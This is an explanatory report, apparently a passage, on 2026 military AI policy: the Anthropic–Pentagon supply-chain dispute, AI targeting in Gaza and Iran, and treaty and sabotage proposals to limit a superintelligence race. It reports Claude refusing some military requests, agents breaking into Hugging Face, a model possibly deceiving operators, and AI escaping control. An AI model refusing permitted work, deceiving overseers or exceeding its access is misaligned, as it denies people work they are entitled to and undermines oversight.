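In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the other law, but found that their own case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary (the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon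 keep Claude out of its systems even though Anthropic won the San Francisco case.

The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The majority took it to include arranging or controlling how a product works, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. The objection is serious because most commercial software comes with limits on its use. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions broad enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

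### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. The company said it had similar limits, but the contract language it published allows "all lawful purposes". The clause on autonomous weapons forbids the AI from directing them independently, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so the clause adds little to existing policy.

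OpenAI's technical conditions may matter more. Its models run only on cloud servers, so a drone that has lost its radio link could not use them. The company also keeps its own safety systems and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI also said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, which would be important if Hegseth weakened the directive. Outsiders cannot confirm this because OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract.

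After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence in early March forbidding the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Because of the word "intentionally", it could be disputed whether the ban applies when the Pentagon collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners.

### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The Pentagon's best argument is that the government voters elected, not Anthropic, should decide how to defend the country. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. If a model refused to translate an intercepted message during an attack, people could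 die.

Amodei agrees that the military should make operational decisions. He told the Pentagon that his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", as NDTV Profit reports, and that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule these weapons out permanently, and wrote in February that they might be critical to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can buy some location and browsing records without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

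The argument about reliability is easier to settle than the one about surveillance, because the Pentagon could test a model and publish at least a summary of the results. If Claude confused civilians with soldiers too often, using it to select targets could break international humanitarian law as well as Anthropic's contract. The disagreement about surveillance is about values, so more testing would not resolve it.

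The Pentagon has a stronger case against a supplier that can interrupt a system already in use than against one that refuses a type of work before signing a contract. It can hire someone else if it knows about a refusal in advance, but a sudden shutdown could leave troops without a tool they depend on. The June memorandum addresses both. It prohibits companies from having the ability to disable a military AI system, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

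The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that a developer could not withdraw a model on its own over safety concerns. If it discovered that its model was deceiving operators, it could ask the government to approve a correction but could not impose one. The Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents, shows why a developer might need to act quickly. A better contract would let the developer suspend a model in a defined safety emergency, with the Pentagon keeping a tested replacement ready.

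*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank has used Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI to support the Pentagon in court. If the technology is so dangerous, a government may be right to want control of it, but the danger is also a reason for limits on the government.

Limits set by companies are weak because a customer can often go elsewhere. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit had stored huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit reportedly moved the data off those servers within days. After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon could still use OpenAI. A law passed by Congress would bind every supplier and have democratic authority. However, the Senate committee's text protects Americans from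 surveillance less specifically than other Democratic bills would.

### AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel and the United States have used AI to help choose targets in war. Outsiders know much less about how often the AI was wrong and how carefully people checked its output.

The Israeli military wrote in November 2023 that it was using a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to produce targets quickly in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, described another system, Lavender, which rated how likely people were to be militants. The magazine's sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly checking that the target was male.

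The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' accounts agree on important points, but no outside investigator has had access to the software or records. Habsora's existence is well established, but the figures for Lavender are credible allegations.

If the reported review time of 20 seconds per name is correct, one person would need about 206 hours, or five working weeks, to review 37,000 names. At half an hour per name, the task would take nearly nine working years. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and a check that only confirmed each person was male would miss almost all the errors among men.

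An Associated Press investigation in February 2025 found that the Israeli military sharply increased its use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI after October 2023, partly to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. A mistranslation could put someone on a target list even if the model never proposed an attack.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that the software included Claude and had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces used AI to sort through data, but said that humans would always decide what to shoot. If the newspaper is right, the Pentagon was relying on Claude in a war while moving to exclude the model.

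The worst known mistake of the war was a strike on an elementary school in Minab, beside an Iranian naval base. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary inquiry blamed outdated targeting data. Nobody has shown that AI caused the mistake. People can make errors from old data as easily as software can, but software that proposes targets faster leaves less time to notice that a building has become a school.

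In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", NDTV reports. The doctrine also contemplates "completely autonomous systems" in the future. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

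### Why rules on autonomous weapons do not reach this software

The draft elements from Geneva do not cover Maven if an officer approves each strike, even if the officer approves every strike Maven proposes. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap because it governs autonomy in weapon systems, and Maven's output is a recommendation. An army could therefore avoid both sets of rules by having a person approve each strike after 20 seconds.

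International humanitarian law still applies to an officer who acts on a computer's recommendation, and the officer still has a duty to check the target. But a court would need to know what the officer saw, how much time he or she had, and what other information was available. Armed forces almost never publish records of these details.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system. Targeting software could then require the same tests and senior approval as an autonomous drone. Maps and weather forecasts also help armies attack, so the definition would need a limit. It could reasonably cover only software that proposes specific people or objects to strike. Armed forces could also record how long officers examine each proposal and how many they reject, and test officers' vigilance by inserting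 known mistakes into the proposals they review during exercises.

### Promises and summits

Voluntary agreements cover more military AI than the proposed rules on autonomous weapons do, but have no means of enforcement. The United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023 and revised it that November. It explicitly includes decision-support systems. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of new systems, test them, train their users, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The February version also asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the November version dropped this.

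The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM.

| Measure | Support | Notable absences or opponents |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 governments, including the US and China | Israel attended but did not sign; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 governments | China, Russia |
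| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 governments, including the US | China |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | 159 votes to 2 | Russia and North Korea voted against |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 governments attending | US, China |

The declining support at the summits suggests that governments have become less willing to make even non-binding promises, although the commitments in each text differed somewhat. The loss of US support matters most, because the United States had written much of the language that other countries adopted and its forces were using AI in a major war within a month of the 2026 summit.

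The 2024 General Assembly resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use, and asked governments for their views. Unlike the Geneva talks, it covers targeting software and other military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States voted against the follow-up resolution in 2025.

The promises in the Political Declaration can still help governments that want to keep them. A small country without its own AI experts can copy another country's testing rules, and an officer can point to a public commitment when a superior wants to skip a review. But endorsing the declaration does not require a government to publish its reviews, let anyone inspect its systems or report a failed strike. An army could deploy targeting software that its officers hardly check, and other endorsing governments would probably learn of it only from a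 leak.

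## Could states agree to limit a military race to superintelligence?

The United States and China could agree to limit a race to superintelligence if leaders on both sides believed they might lose control of the technology by racing, and if each side could check what the other was doing. Neither government has accepted any limit. In 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to one American official, to keep humans involved in military decisions, while continuing to compete.

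The Trump administration calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or "SI", so an American statement about an "SI race" can refer to competition over today's chips and chatbots. Researchers who warn of a race to superintelligence mean a race to build systems that do not exist yet.

### Why each side might race

A superintelligent system might find an enemy's submarines, break into its networks or design better weapons than any human team could. A government that expects this will want to get the system first. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters in November 2026, according to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times.

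Suppose countries A and B each decide once whether to race or hold back. The scores below are invented. Higher is better, and A's score comes first.

| Choices | If racing is safe | If racing may lead to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A races, B holds back | 10, 0 | 2, −6 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 10 | −6, 2 |
| Both race | 4, 4 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If racing is safe, A does better by racing, whatever B does. A gets 10 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

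The last column assumes a 20% chance of losing control of the AI if one country races and 25% if both do, because each then has less time for testing. Both countries score −30 if control is lost, whoever caused it. A country that races alone now has an expected score of 80% of 10 minus 20% of 30, which is 2. A should hold back if B does, since 6 is better than 2, but it should still race if B races, since −4.5 is better than −6. A's best choice now depends on whether it trusts B to hold back. With these scores, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 27% chance that B will too.

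But both leaders have to believe in the danger. A leader who thought a lone racer had less than a 10% chance of losing control would race even if the rival held back, and the rival, expecting this, would probably race too.

A country can even do better by holding back when its rival races. If a second racer raised the risk from 20% to 40%, A would expect a payoff of −9.6 from joining the race and −6 from staying out. The best choice therefore depends largely on how much danger a country's own programme adds, which nobody has measured. Experts' estimates of even the overall risk differ too widely to settle the numbers in the table.

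Governments can watch each other and change course, which makes cooperation easier than in a game played only once. But there are more than two competitors, and most of them are companies. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could skimp on safety to gain speed. In their model, the risk of disaster grew with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also grew when teams knew more about each other's progress, so openness alone may not make a race safer.

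The United States and China are close enough in AI that both are tempted to keep racing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

### A national crash programme

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that would match or surpass people at every mental task). The commission wanted multi-year government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules.

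If a rival will build superintelligence anyway, a state that holds back only gives that rival the advantage. A government programme might also protect its models from theft better than a company would. And a large lead could leave time for safety tests, since a country a year ahead could spend six months on them and still finish first.

That lead may not exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A crash programme might lengthen the lead, but it might also persuade China to start its own. The commission offered little evidence that China already had such a programme.

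The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Allied investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one. Despite the project's secrecy, Soviet spies inside it helped Moscow test a bomb by 1949.

The case for a crash programme is strongest if the rival is certain to race and the winner can control what it builds, because finishing first is no advantage without that control.

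### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that an American crash programme would invite attack. They described an alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side can win a nuclear war and so neither should start one.

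A government would first use spies and satellites to watch its rival's projects. If a project looked likely to give the rival a decisive advantage, hackers could corrupt the training run or cut the power, and the government would fire missiles at the data centre only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make these steps clear in advance and to put large data centres far from cities.

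Deterrence can work even if countries don't trust each other and don't believe they could lose control of a superintelligence. In the table's "safe" column, a country that races alone gets 10. If sabotage would reduce that to 0 at least half the time, racing is worth at most 5, so the country does better by holding back and getting 6.

The main difficulty is knowing when to act. Governments can count data centres by satellite, but the decisive advance might be a new algorithm running on chips a country already has. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, but if it acts early, it may bomb an ordinary commercial data centre in a nuclear-armed state. That could start the kind of war that makes military AI dangerous.

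Sabotage also encourages the targeted state to hide its work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons through a larger, secret programme. A trained AI model is easier to hide than a reactor, because a copy of its weights fits on a few disks.

MAIM also does nothing about a system that escapes its makers before outsiders notice it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" with a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

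### A treaty that caps training

Researchers have proposed treaties to cap AI training since at least 2023. That year, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* suggested banning any AI system that needed more than an agreed amount of computing. Under the proposal in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), chips would report their use to an international agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

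Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed version at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so their draft limits the amount of training instead:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 computing operations, or add more than 10^23 to a model that already exists.
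- Runs above 10^22 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present and may see all the code and data.
- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a declared site that inspectors can visit.
- Governments must stop research that would make general AI more capable or defeat the inspections.

The United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, each with a veto. Parties could punish violators with sanctions and, if those failed, with other means of disrupting their projects. The treaty therefore keeps the threat of sabotage, but only as a last resort against countries that break the rules or refuse to join.

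The argument for a treaty is that a superintelligence nobody can control would threaten every country, including the one that built it. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so a safe limit has to be well below the dangerous level. People could keep using most existing models, and governments could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues expect the limit to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

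Under the draft, companies would have to abandon most of their plans, and the United States would give up its lead. The cap is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would ban training another like it. The largest version of Evo 2, a biology model, also exceeds the cap and would need an exemption.

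Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever built. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners. If it is decades away, the monitoring would restrict people's freedom for a long time before it prevented anything.

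They also acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement yet. Some American politicians want to move even faster. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and wrote that it "can't wait until 2027". But at the APEC summit the same month, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules.

### A coordinated slowdown

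Dario Amodei argued for slowing AI development without a ban in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

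A slowdown would give safety researchers and legislators more time, and customers would still get better models. It could also start without a treaty. Evaluators inside a company could spot a dangerous ability in a model months before its release.

Each company still has an incentive to cheat, because it gains by moving slightly faster than it promised. "Pace" is also harder to define than a limit on computing. For example, it is unclear whether a company that trains fewer models but improves them more counts as slower. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also break competition law unless the government permits it. Amodei has a commercial interest in a slower race, since it could protect the leading companies from challengers.

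A pact among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. If the estimate of a six-month American lead is roughly right, the pact could give the American companies a few months before they had to choose between speeding up and losing their lead. That time would be useful for fixing known safety problems, but it would probably be too short to work out how to control superintelligence.

### How inspectors could check

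Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody can test whether an AI system will do harm the way inspectors can test a warhead. A cap on training avoids part of this problem, because training requires chips, buildings and electricity, which are physical and can be inspected.

Chips are the best starting point for an agreement. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Under the MIRI draft, officials would track new chips as they leave the factory. Governments would have 120 days to find existing large clusters and move them to declared sites, and would then update the list of clusters every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

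China's claim to Taiwan makes this awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants, which international inspectors visit even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Finding a data centre is easier than knowing what it is used for, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. Engineers are working on chips that could produce usage reports the owner cannot fake, but these are not ready. Inspectors would therefore need access to the machines at first, and companies would have to trust rival governments' inspectors with some of their most valuable secrets.

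Electricity use can reveal a large training project. The following estimates assume that H100 chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed for 100 days, and exclude power for cooling.

| Size of training run | H100s needed | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | About 290 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^25 | About 2,900 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^26 | About 29,000 | 20 megawatts |
| 10^27 | About 290,000 | 205 megawatts |

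The largest project would use as much electricity as about 170,000 American homes, and intelligence agencies could easily find it. The smallest would use as much as 170 homes do and could fit in the basement of an office building. The draft's low cap leaves a wide margin of safety, but it also means that some violations would be small enough to hide. A cap of 10^26 would be much easier to enforce but would allow much more dangerous models.

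A government that wanted to cheat could keep a few hundred chips off its list and install them at a military base. Each side would suspect the other of this, because neither has a complete record of the chips already sold. Smuggling makes the records less complete. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions a Nvidia-related investigation into alleged smuggling of high-end chips. Knowing who owns chips also reveals little about who uses them, because Chinese organisations have rented computing power in other countries without buying restricted chips. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

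Human sources may be the best protection against a hidden site. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could reward whistleblowers. Exiles and spies exposed Iran's hidden enrichment plants, but only after years of construction.

An open violation would be quicker. A country with 100,000 H100s at a declared site could expel the inspectors and complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Other governments would know at once but would have only a month to respond. Destroying the chips would give them far more time, but Scher and colleagues decided against it because it would also end most safe uses of AI.

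### Sixteen chips and a five-year run

The draft lets people own up to 16 H100s without monitoring because few individuals have that many. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% of full speed, 16 chips do about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to reach the limit of 10^24 operations.

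The same chips would reach 10^22 operations, the level that requires approval, in 18 days. Scher and colleagues say about one week, which is right only if the chips run at nearly full speed or use less precise 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and some developers already train with them. At 40% of that higher speed, the five years would fall to two and a half.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit much more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, an unmonitored owner of 16 H100s would need much less time to match a model that takes 10^24 operations today.

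| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |

A cheater who waited eighteen months and then trained for just under a year would finish in about two and a half years, half the time it would take if they started today. The same trend affects runs at declared sites, where in a little over four years a run of 10^24 operations could match one that takes 10^26 today.

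This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research as well as large training runs. They would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A sudden discovery would be the hardest to handle. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

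Cheaters could also combine small clusters. Twenty groups of 16 chips would cost about $10 million and could complete 10^24 operations in three months, or in six if slow connections halved their speed. This would be illegal under the draft, which treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But it would be hard to detect because each site would look legal on its own, and records of chip sales would help more than satellites.

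The treaty would still have some value. Scher and colleagues consider models at the 10^24 limit safe with the algorithms of 2025, so a small violation would not immediately produce superintelligence. But the treaty would need both good inspections and slow progress in algorithms, and governments can measure chips much better than algorithmic progress.

### What the United States has done at home

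In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required a Pentagon committee, the AI Futures Steering Committee, to examine AI that might match or surpass human abilities, including rivals' efforts to build it, and to consider how people could keep the power to override it. The committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The act does not limit what anyone may build, nor does it create the crash programme that the commission wanted. The previous year's act addressed nuclear launch decisions and also set no limit on AI development.

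On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit. A few days later, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

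Outside auditors could make a later agreement easier to check if they are allowed to see how much computing power a company uses and share the figure with the government. But the accord does not cap training or slow anyone down, and it does not cover any Chinese companies.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November. The White House said they had also agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording",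 according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the governments had confirmed it for the 27th, but neither seems to have announced a result. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's account of that meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, and neither side announced a major breakthrough. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened controls on chip exports and Beijing had threatened to retaliate.

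Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, gave the most specific account of the Shenzhen talks the next day. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. However, VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. It is also unclear whether a drone strike would count as a "major" action.

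The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not slow a race to build more powerful AI. According to Frudd, Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead".

The incident channel could also keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think it was deliberate. A quick call could help, but only if the American government knew what had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to pass on. California's SB 53 already requires some of these reports, but they go to a state office. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund,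 raised a more basic question with AFP about who would answer the phone at each end.

The dialogue may also cover testing. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. He has also named uncontrollable agents and the spread of biological and cyber weapons to private groups as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China and the United States both lose if a terrorist gets such a weapon, so these subjects should be easier to agree on than limits on their own programmes. But a company may not want to explain a test if doing so would also reveal how to build a better model.

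### What a smaller agreement could do

A treaty like MIRI's is a long way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that arms control for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two sides can agree on.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose starting with transparency and gradually adding limits. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The agreement made a test less likely to be mistaken for an attack, though it did not stop either side from building missiles.

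An AI version could require each government to announce training runs above 10^27 operations and the safety tests planned for them. Power use would make most such runs hard to hide, so the other side could check the announcements without sending inspectors. Trump might accept this more readily than a cap. According to Frudd, Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

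Announcements could also make the race worse. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that knew more about each other's progress took greater risks. Similarly, a government that learned its rival was about to train a much larger AI system might rush to match it. The safety tests would therefore matter more than the announcements. If both sides had to finish the same tests before using a new system, neither would gain as much by skipping them.
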